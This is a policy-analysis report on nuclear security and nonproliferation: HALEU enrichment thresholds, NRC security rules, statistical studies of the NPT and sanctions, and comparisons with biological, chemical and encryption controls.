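Regulators chose the 20 per cent line between low and highly enriched uranium, partly for economic reasons. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) traced its history in Science. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission used studies by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to decide which research reactors the country could safely export. It concluded that uranium enriched to below 10 per cent was useless for weapons in any amount, but that a large enough quantity enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent could be used in a weapon. It allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 per cent, but only in small quantities.

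After a new study in the 1960s, the commission dropped the limit on quantity from the American security rules and exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20 per cent. Its successor, the NRC, did the same in 1979. Kemp and colleagues could not establish why, because the details are still secret. They suggest that regulators saw little danger in the small amounts at research reactors, and that industry advisers expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which is much better bomb material.

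Neither assumption fits the reactors that companies now want to build. Many designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), here meaning uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, and most designers prefer 19.75 per cent. The US government is funding more than ten designs whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. Under the convention, 25 kg of uranium at 20 per cent falls in Category I because it contains 5 kg of uranium-235, but ten tonnes at 19.75 per cent fall in Category II even though they contain almost two tonnes of uranium-235.

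Kemp and colleagues argue that a single reactor might hold enough high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) for a bomb. They want the US weapons laboratories to study the risk again, and they think fuel for power reactors should stay below 10 to 12 per cent enrichment. If a company uses higher enrichments, they would put large quantities in Category I, which requires guards to prevent a theft, while Category II requires early detection. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, later proposed a threshold of about 20 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent.

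The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also objected, reasonably, to the United States changing an international definition on its own. The research reactors' record is weaker evidence, since the original argument is that power reactors would need far more HALEU than research reactors ever did.

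*On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Cosgrove and Read, 2024) argues that such a weapon would be much harder to make than Kemp and colleagues suggest. Its better argument is about cost. The claim that a lower enrichment limit would have "modest" economic effects rests on a workshop paper about very small reactors. Some small high-temperature reactors would not work with uranium enriched to only 10 per cent, and fast reactors that run on uranium need more than 12 per cent. If designers switched those fast reactors to plutonium, the lower limit might increase the risk.

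The form of the fuel also affects proliferation risk. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels in Reactors* looks at fuel made of tiny coated particles inside pebbles. A thief would have to take about 150,000 pebbles, two years' supply for a reactor that uses them, to have even a theoretical chance of making one weapon. This reassurance doesn't extend to fast reactors that use metal fuel.

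Outsiders can't settle how usable HALEU is in a weapon, because the best evidence is classified. Cosgrove and Read agree that a new study is reasonable. The NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, said in 2025 that it was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies, but no result appears to be public yet. There may still be time for the study, since the supply of HALEU is uncertain. In August 2026 GAO found that the energy department had not documented whether its measures were enough to make companies expand production.

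Guarding the fuel better is easier to agree on than lowering the enrichment limit, because it would not rule out any reactor design, but it would do little to stop a government from diverting its own fuel. Kemp and colleagues warn that a country with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". The American Nuclear Society calls this claim inflammatory and unsupported. If Kemp and colleagues are even roughly right, the IAEA's goal of detecting the diversion of uranium enriched below 20 per cent within one year is far too slow.

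### The design basis threat

A nuclear site also has to prepare for attackers, whose number and weapons are much less certain than the properties of uranium. Regulators therefore decide in advance what attackers a site must be able to withstand, and the official description of them is called the design basis threat. Each government sets its own. In the United States, the NRC writes one for sabotage and another for theft, and applies them to power reactors and to fuel plants with Category I material.

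The public version describes attackers in general terms, including their training, weapons and vehicles, and whether an employee is helping them. The exact numbers are secret. The company that runs the site designs its own defence and writes plans for security, emergencies and guard training, which the NRC must approve. To test the defence, a mock attacking force tries to reach important equipment while the guards try to stop it. Since 2005 the law has required such an exercise at least every three years.

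The description of the threat changes mainly after something has gone wrong. The NRC added a vehicle bomb in 1994, the year after the first bombing of the World Trade Center and after a man drove through the gates at Three Mile Island. After the attacks of September 2001, it reviewed its rules, and on 29 April 2003 it issued orders that described a tougher threat. Congress then gave it 12 factors to consider. The NRC proposed a permanent rule in November 2005 and published the final version, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), in March 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the revised rule assumed, among other things, that attackers could split into several teams.

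When the NRC revised its design basis threat after the 2001 attacks, it refused to require defences against large airliners or against a group of 19 attackers, the number thought to have taken part in 2001, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. It said that other federal bodies, including the military, dealt with threats from the air. This division of labour is defensible, since a power company cannot provide military air defence. But it means the design basis threat describes what the government expects private guards to handle, and a real attacker could be stronger.

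The current revision leaves the threat alone and loosens the defence. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June under President Trump's order of 2025, would make these changes:

- Power plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They could rely partly on the police, or entirely with the NRC's approval.
- Each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, though the site would still hold at least one a year.
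- Some stores of spent fuel away from working reactors would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat.

The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and working hours, to save $45 million to $52 million a year, or about half a million dollars per reactor. The agency argues that companies now have long experience and better detection equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that local police may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. It also says the new standard would tolerate a larger release of radiation than the one at Three Mile Island.

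The government is changing the tests at the same time. In April the commissioners decided that by 2028 plant owners will run the mock attacks while the government watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Owners have an interest in passing, so it is worrying that the exercises will be both fewer and less independent.

For HALEU, the proposal would tighten security instead. It would require "prompt" detection of a theft and measures to delay anyone taking fuel in bulk. The current rules for Category II material date from 1979, and the NRC added no measures for it after 2001, when only research and test reactors held such amounts. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the proposed change a bright spot. The security proposal was still not final in late October 2026, when the NRC completed the first major change to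 its reactor rules under the order, as ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports.

### Drones, hackers and an occupied power station

Small drones don't fit the division of labour that the NRC chose in 2007, which made attacks from the air the military's concern, because one person can buy and fly them. In February 2025 a drone with an explosive charge punched a hole in the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. The NRC's proposal would clarify that plants' reporting of suspicious aircraft covers uncrewed ones, which would help with warning but wouldn't stop a drone.

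In 2007 the NRC added cyberattack to the threat that plants must defend against, and from 2009 it required them to have cybersecurity programmes. It now wants to cut about 19 per cent of the controls in its guidance. Plants have never filed a report under the special rule for cyber incidents, and have used the ordinary safety and security reports instead. That could mean serious incidents are rare, or that the rule was badly designed.

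*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes workshops where nuclear security experts and AI developers discussed how advanced AI might help an attacker. Most participants expected it to help mainly with choosing a target and planning, because a model can sift large amounts of public information about a site. Some doubted that this help was new. At the most dangerous sites, an attacker would probably still have to get in physically, and someone who wanted a crude bomb would still need the nuclear material. The experts' view therefore supports the narrow claim about stability, though it is a judgement from 2025 about a technology that is changing quickly.

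War is a much larger problem for site security. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022 after a fight that set a training building on fire. No plant's guards could have stopped them. Design basis threats focus on criminals and terrorists, and a 1967 American rule excuses companies from defending reactors against a foreign enemy.

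All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia had stopped producing power by September 2022, but the pumps that cool their fuel still need electricity. By late 2025 the plant had lost all its outside power ten times, once for about a month, and had to run on diesel generators. IAEA staff stationed there since September 2022 can report what they see but can't protect the power lines.

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations when those attacks could release dangerous amounts of radiation. In May 2023, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi asked the Security Council to support five principles for protecting Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, including no attacks from or against the plant and no heavy weapons there. The principles were not a treaty, and drones and shelling continued to endanger the site.

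The danger of the occupation is a release of radiation, which an army can cause without acquiring bomb material. The occupation has little to do with the spread of nuclear weapons, since Russia already has them and the reactors use low-enriched fuel.

### How far the rules have lagged

| Change in the threat | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge designs reach Pakistan, 1975 | Detailed export list for centrifuge parts, 1984 | 9 years |
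| Inspectors discover Iraq's hidden programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years |
| Terrorist attacks of September 2001 | NRC orders, 2003, and a permanent rule, 2007 | Under 2 years, then 4 more |
| US industry asks for large supplies of HALEU, 2018 | NRC proposes stronger protection, 2026 | 8 years, and not yet final |
| Russia occupies Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | No new binding international rule | More than 4 years so far |

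The dates are partly a matter of choice, and some proposed rules are never adopted. In December 2007 the NRC proposed security requirements for an underground store of nuclear waste and dropped them in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). The fastest response in the table was an order from one regulator to companies it already licensed, while changes that needed many governments to agree took much longer.

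These delays did less harm to efforts to prevent proliferation and theft than they might have, because the late rules still applied to the right material. Even a state with a small, well-hidden centrifuge plant has to produce kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a weapon. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is the main challenge to this argument, because it falls outside the strictest controls and some of it may always have needed them.

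An attacker who wants to sabotage a reactor doesn't need plutonium or enriched uranium, as a bomb-maker does, and can use whatever weapons are available at the time. The stable-threat condition therefore holds fairly well for keeping bomb material out of the wrong hands but poorly for protecting power stations, where a rule that is ten years late may prepare guards for a different attack from the one they face.

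## What studies across countries say held proliferation back

South Korea cancelled its French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure, but nobody can know for certain what South Korea would have done without that pressure. Since the early 2000s, political scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing many countries at once. A typical data set has one row for each country in each year, which records whether the country was seeking or holding nuclear weapons, along with its wealth, industry, rivals, allies and treaties. A regression then estimates how the chance of a weapons programme changes with one of these factors while the others stay the same.

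In one of the first such studies, published in 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they faced military threats, had no great-power protector and traded little with the rest of the world. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, looked separately at which countries start a weapons programme and which acquire a weapon. Threats mattered for both. NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

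Those two seemingly contradictory results on the NPT would both be true if the countries that joined were mostly the ones that didn't want a bomb anyway.

### Why treaty members look restrained

Suppose 20 out of 100 states want a bomb. Half of those 20 start a programme, whether or not they have joined the treaty, so the treaty has no effect. The 80 states that don't want a bomb all join because they lose nothing by it. Four of the 20 join too.

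| States compared | Members that start a programme | Non-members that start a programme |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2 of 84 (2%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| The 30 with a military rival | 2 of 18 (11%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| The 20 that want a bomb | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

A researcher who compares all of the treaty's members with all non-members would conclude that it is extremely effective. Comparing only states that have a military rival helps, because those states are more likely to want a bomb, but it still shows a large effect that isn't real. Only a comparison among states that want a bomb gives the right answer, and governments hide whether they want one.

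CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that a government may join the treaty sincerely, and a later one may regret it but stay in because expelling the inspectors would alarm powerful countries. In that case the treaty does restrain the state, even though the state did not want a bomb when it joined. An ideal experiment would assign membership at random, but governments choose whether to join.

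### Nuclear aid and the bomb

Studies of nuclear suppliers have a version of the same problem, because countries that want a bomb seek help. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they received "sensitive" help, meaning help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Many recipients were already trying to get the bomb, as Pakistan was when China helped it, so they should be compared with other countries that were also trying, and there are few of those. The basic result is still believable, since fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get.

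It is less clear whether ordinary civil help has the same effect. In another study from 2009, *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more civil nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military disputes. His *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, also from 2009, examined more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that exporters' concern about proliferation explained who got them.

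The IAEA's aid may have contributed to proliferation. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) used data on the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972 and found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. They argue that the aid makes a weapons programme cheaper, but it could also be that governments already considering a bomb ask for this kind of help. Either explanation complicates the idea that a central authority holds proliferation back, because the same agency provides the aid and carries out the inspections.

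In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller reports that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. His finding contradicts an earlier warning from Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that such programmes offered the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons".

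Miller's result seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's and with Brown and Kaplow's because they measure different things. A cooperation agreement or a training project in plutonium chemistry gives a country knowledge without much of the monitoring and exposure to sanctions that, as described earlier, come with a power programme. So the kind of help probably matters more than the amount.

### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

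Selection can also hide a success. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that it has hidden the success of American sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but Miller finds that the threat has deterred countries from starting them.

Suppose ten governments want a bomb. Seven depend on the United States for trade or defence, and the threat of sanctions stops them from starting. The other three are more isolated, so they go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. The record then shows sanctions failing every time they were used, although the threat of them stopped most of the governments that wanted a bomb. In the notation used earlier, the only countries left to punish are those for which C, the cost of punishment, is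 low.

Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries had begun their programmes before the threat became credible, so they fit his account even though they stopped partway. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

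That can be read as 11 starts in the first 20 years and two in the next 34. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of two or fewer of the 13 starts coming after 1980 would be less than one in a thousand. The slowdown is therefore very unlikely to be luck, even with so few cases.

The cause is much harder to identify, because so much else changed at the same time. In a roundtable on Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, the reviewer MacDonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was restricting the market in the same years. NPT membership was also growing quickly. A regression can do little to separate causes that arrived together and affected the same countries.

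### How much NPT membership adds

In their 2016 paper *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with selection effects. They counted 13 earlier statistical studies of the NPT. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Their own method, as CSIS explains it, has three steps:

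1. Estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, using what researchers can observe about it.
2. Pair a member with a non-member that had a similar chance of ratifying and looked similar in other ways.
3. Run the regression on these pairs only, leaving out countries that have no good match.

The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for a non-member, compared with 1.14 per cent for a similar member.

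The method can only match countries on what researchers can see. Suppose the treaty did nothing and the whole difference came from hidden ambition. Ambition would then have to be

6.65 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 5.8

times as common among the outsiders as among members that looked the same on paper. That is a lot, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that a hidden factor would have to be large to reverse their result. But it isn't absurd. The countries that stayed outside for many years included India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, and refusing to sign was itself a fairly good sign of what a government wanted.

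The treaty probably had some effect, though a smaller one than the sixfold difference. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government determined to build a bomb could refuse to join, or could leave, as North Korea did.

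Treaty membership may even protect some countries that break their commitments. Kaplow (2015) measured how strongly a country's treaty memberships suggested that it opposed proliferation. Among countries that pursued weapons, those whose memberships suggested stronger opposition were less likely to suffer sanctions or attacks on their nuclear plants. Many scholars would expect the opposite, because they think breaking a promise is worse than never having made one. If Kaplow is right, joining treaties can lower q, the chance of punishment after detection, while inspections raise p, the chance of timely detection.

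### How far so few cases can go

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. Asterisk quotes him as an example of the pessimism of the time. He was generalising from three or four countries, and most of the next few dozen to gain the ability did not build the weapons.

Modern studies have more data, but even with 7,500 rows they are limited by the small number of programme launches. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for every factor in a regression of this kind, so the 17 launches in Bleek's count can support one or two factors. Many studies include far more. The start dates are also often uncertain because the programmes were secret, and moving one or two dates can change a result.

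In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) tested the factors this literature uses to explain proliferation. Most did not explain the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, Solingen agreed that most of the statistical work explains little and fails to predict cases outside the data it was based on.

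An explanation can be right even if it predicts poorly. With 17 launches in 7,500 rows, a model that always predicts "no new programme" is right 99.8 per cent of the time, and almost no other model can beat that. But a factor that doesn't improve forecasts is a poor basis for confident advice to governments.

Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, built models from one period, tested them on others, and found that the drivers of proliferation have shifted since 1945. An average over 1945–2000 may therefore be a poor guide to how a government today would decide whether to seek nuclear weapons.

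Kaplow (2022) found that between 1968 and 2010, members of the non-proliferation system were more likely to pursue weapons when more violations had occurred recently. He argues that each government complies only as long as it believes others will, and that it bases this belief on their past compliance. Violations tend to cluster in time, so some other change in the same years could explain the pattern. If the effect is real, the harm from an unpunished violation goes beyond one extra nuclear state, because other members also become more likely to pursue weapons.

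### Other explanations for restraint

The seven conditions mostly describe obstacles, and several scholars think the answer lies elsewhere.

**Alliances.** In a 2014 overview of research, Gartzke and Kroenig report that security guarantees make their recipients less interested in a bomb of their own. The selection problem probably makes this effect look too small, because the United States gave its firmest promises to rich countries with dangerous neighbours, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which had more reason than most to want a bomb. The statistics are less able to separate the effect of the promise from that of the threat behind it, since the two usually came together, as in South Korea. In 2015, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the whole nonproliferation system as collusion between the superpowers, who each gained from keeping their own clients non-nuclear.

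*Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen's comparison of East Asia and the Middle East, explains nuclear restraint through domestic politics. In her account, leaders whose power depends on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would frighten away their partners, while leaders who depend on a closed economy have less to lose. Miller's finding that only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have pursued weapons since the late 1970s fits this view as well as his own. The two views differ on whether American threats were necessary. On Solingen's view, export-dependent leaders would have held back anyway, because pursuing the bomb would damage trade and investment even without a sanctions law.

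Jo and Gartzke thought claims about domestic politics were "much exaggerated". Way and Weeks (2012) reply that earlier studies were wrong to focus on how democratic a country was. They separate dictators who rule personally from those who answer to a party or an army, and find that the personal rulers are much more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

**Leaders.** In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans uses speeches to study how French, Australian, Argentine and Indian leaders saw their countries. He argues that few leaders really want the bomb, and that the exceptions are those with the mix of fear and national pride described earlier. His measure is hard to apply to 150 countries. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, use a simpler one, whether a leader had once been a rebel, and find that former rebels are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.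 A leader's past has one advantage over treaty membership as evidence, because a government's nuclear plans cannot have caused that past.

Hymans later argued that many governments wanted a bomb but managed their projects badly. By his count in *Botching the Bomb* (2012), successful projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. Only three of the ten projects begun since 1970 had succeeded. He blames rulers who bullied their scientists and put favourites in charge.

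Export controls, sanctions and air strikes also became more common after 1970, so they could explain some of the delay in weapons projects. Libya is probably the strongest evidence for Hymans's argument, because it could buy centrifuges but could not put them to use. If he is right, some of the failures credited to the non-proliferation system would have happened without it, and a well-run government would find it easier to build a weapon than those failures suggest.

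### When states can accept inspection

These explanations concern why a government might want a bomb or fail to build one. A separate line of theory asks when governments can agree to be inspected at all. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. Let a be the least inspection that would catch cheating in time, and b the most that a state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

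a ≤ b

They apply this to Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have exposed Saddam Hussein's government to attack. Stalin objected to inspectors in 1946 for a similar reason.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains how a technology affects both limits. If inspectors can easily tell its civil uses from its military ones, they need to see less, so *a* is low. If the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will also see many other things, so *b* is low.

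| | Kept apart from other activities | Woven into them |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and military uses easy to tell apart | Agreement is easiest | Agreement is possible with light inspection |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Agreement is possible with intrusive inspection | Agreement is unlikely |

Uranium enrichment seems to belong in the lower left of the table. Inspectors have to go inside the plants to see what the centrifuges are making, but there are few plants, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's army. Submarine reactors are harder because inspecting their fuel could reveal naval secrets. Kaplow (2015), in *The Canary in the Nuclear Submarine*, argues that using the safeguards exemption for that fuel today would amount to admitting a weapons programme, though he worries that a country like Brazil could make using the exemption look normal.

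The safe limit on disclosure also depends on politics. A government can safely share a list of its centrifuge plants until another country starts bombing them, so the attacks on Iran lowered the limit there without any change in the technology. The theory explains agreements better than it explains restraint, since many governments never wanted the weapons inspectors would look for.

### The evidence for each condition

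| Condition | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A bargain backed by the great powers | Statistical, from work on the NPT, guarantees and sanctions | The parts of the bargain are hard to separate |
| Few actors and suppliers | Statistical, from work on sensitive aid | Countries that want a bomb seek out suppliers |
| Central authority | Indirect, since NPT members also accept IAEA inspection | Nobody has isolated the IAEA's effect, and its aid may do harm |
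| Measurable activity | Cases and theory | Nearly all inspected states face similar methods |
| Controllable material | Physics and cases | Every bomb needs it, so there is no comparison group |
| A stable threat | No statistical test | The same materials matter in every country |
| Insurance-backed enforcement | No controlled test, even for reactor safety | All American operators belong to the system |

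The great-power bargain has the best support, because three groups of studies with different data and different flaws reach similar conclusions. Its strength also varied a good deal between countries, and a regression can't estimate an effect without such variation. The norm against nuclear weapons is almost as hard to test as the physical conditions because it affects every government at once. Kaplow's work on violations comes closest to testing it.

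Comparing countries cannot show how much the difficulty of making plutonium held proliferation back, because plutonium is equally hard to make in Sweden and in Libya. Testing that effect would require comparing nuclear weapons with weapons whose ingredients are easier to make. The regressions that support the bargain are therefore not enough reason to rank it above controllable material.

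## Which conditions are missing for chemical weapons, biology and encryption

Bacteria and nerve agents are much easier to make than plutonium. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, is often just software. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, fought hardest over encryption exports in the 1990s, and opened a ban on chemical weapons for signature in 1993. Of these attempts at control, only the chemical weapons ban produced a working system of inspection.

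### Biology: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but has no central authority to check what states hold. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can stop any action. Otherwise the system consists mainly of national laws, export controls and states' reports on their own activities (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*). *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) adds that the reports vary in quality and that not every member takes part.

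The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug company. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, according to Cross and Carus in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

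American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until late in the Cold War. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of its scale, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped after a few years and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

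### Why inspectors can't count germs

Unlike uranium in a store, living organisms multiply, so a starting mass m becomes

m × 2ⁿ

after n doublings. *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, can double every 30 minutes. At that rate one milligram becomes about a kilogram after 20 doublings, or ten hours, if it has enough food and a large enough tank.

No quantity of germs can serve as a threshold the way 8 kg does for plutonium, because a whole stock can be grown from one frozen vial. An inspector who finds a milligram missing therefore can't say how serious the loss is, and a government could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards. Many dangerous organisms also live in nature, so watching the laboratories would not account for the world's supply.

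Biology has a few exceptions. Toxins don't multiply, and the chemical weapons treaty also covers two of them, ricin and saxitoxin. Smallpox no longer circulates, and only two laboratories officially hold the virus, which makes it the nearest thing in biology to controllable material. But in 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a company.

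Measurable activity is also missing. Most past weapons programmes had fewer than 100 staff, and Cross and Carus consider weapons research almost indistinguishable from civilian research. A large military programme is easier to spot because it needs special munitions, trained units and exercises.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

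In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said that further changes would not make it acceptable. American officials argued that inspections would catch few cheats but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would have been more intrusive than the United States thought it could safely allow.

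Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make a cover story harder to maintain. Both arguments have some force, because regular visits might well have exposed a program as large as Biopreparat and still missed a team of 50 people. That September, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research, which made American motives look more mixed.

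The great powers had therefore agreed to ban the weapons but not to accept inspection. Members are now discussing verification again, as one of seven topics for a review conference in 2027. After their August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in a September speech for a binding protocol with effective verification (Novosti, *LAVROV UPOZORIO*). The US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby (CBW Magazine, 2025) think that progress is unlikely soon and that any later agreement will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

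### Screening orders for DNA

Biology also lacks the condition of few actors and suppliers, since universities, start-ups and contract laboratories around the world work in it. The closest thing to a suppliers' cartel is among the companies that make DNA to order. Many of them check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that no binding global standard requires screening of synthetic DNA orders. The most detailed rules come from an industry consortium and apply only to its members. The European Union has no uniform requirement either. A 2024 American framework covers purchases made with federal research money, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A laboratory that makes its own DNA on a benchtop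 machine places no order to screen. AI design tools can also produce variants that existing screening software is less likely to recognise, although software updates have substantially reduced this weakness.

Screening makes a dangerous order harder to place and more likely to be noticed, but one capable outsider is enough to defeat it, as with the nuclear suppliers' cartel.

Biology has no insurance-backed enforcement comparable to the American reactor system. Kato and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the designer, the DNA company or the laboratory would be liable for harm, which makes the risk hard to insure. The biological threat also changes over time. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes threats to agriculture and military equipment as well as AI-enabled risks. The convention's broad wording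 still covers new agents, but a list of known germs can go out of date.

### Encryption: controls on something anyone can copy

During the Cold War the United States put encryption on its list of munitions and required a licence to export it. This control was manageable while governments and a few companies made most of the cipher machines. In the 1970s academics published strong encryption methods, and by the 1990s an ordinary computer could run them.

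The export rules depended on key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker can try them all. From 1992 companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily. Such keys have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. By 1997 a graduate student could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Netscape's American customers could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values.

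US export controls did not keep strong encryption in the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer export a printed book of encryption code but not the same code on a disk.

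A nuclear supplier has to make another centrifuge for each customer, but one leaked program can supply everyone. If N people lawfully hold a program and each has a small chance ε of posting it abroad, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If 10,000 people hold a program and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is above 99.99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the chance of a leak approaches certainty as more people use the program.

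Foreign companies could also write their own encryption software. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. American companies complained that export controls cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the US government let them export consumer encryption products with any key length to most countries after a one-time review. This ended the attempt to keep strong encryption from foreigners, though some licensing rules remain.

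Most of the seven conditions no longer held by then, if they ever had. National licensing offices were the only central authority. The main exporting countries agreed in 1998 to limit mass-market products to 64-bit keys but dropped the limit two years later, so there was no lasting bargain backed by the great powers. Nobody could count the copies in use, and no insurer had a role in enforcement. Each limit on key length also went out of date as computers became faster. Vermeer argues that effective governance usually focuses on physical assets, and he advises caution about applying the encryption model elsewhere.

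The controls mostly affected people they were not aimed at. Many foreigners used the weak version of a browser because they were given it, while a spy or a criminal could download stronger encryption. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which attackers could exploit. Giving up the controls was probably right, since banks and online shops needed strong encryption too.

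### Chemical weapons: inspection without scarce materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Its central authority is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats its members more equally than the NPT does, because it requires all of them to give up their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest chemical arsenals, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them. The convention also bans trade with non-members in the most sensitive chemicals, which makes staying outside more expensive for a country with a chemical industry.

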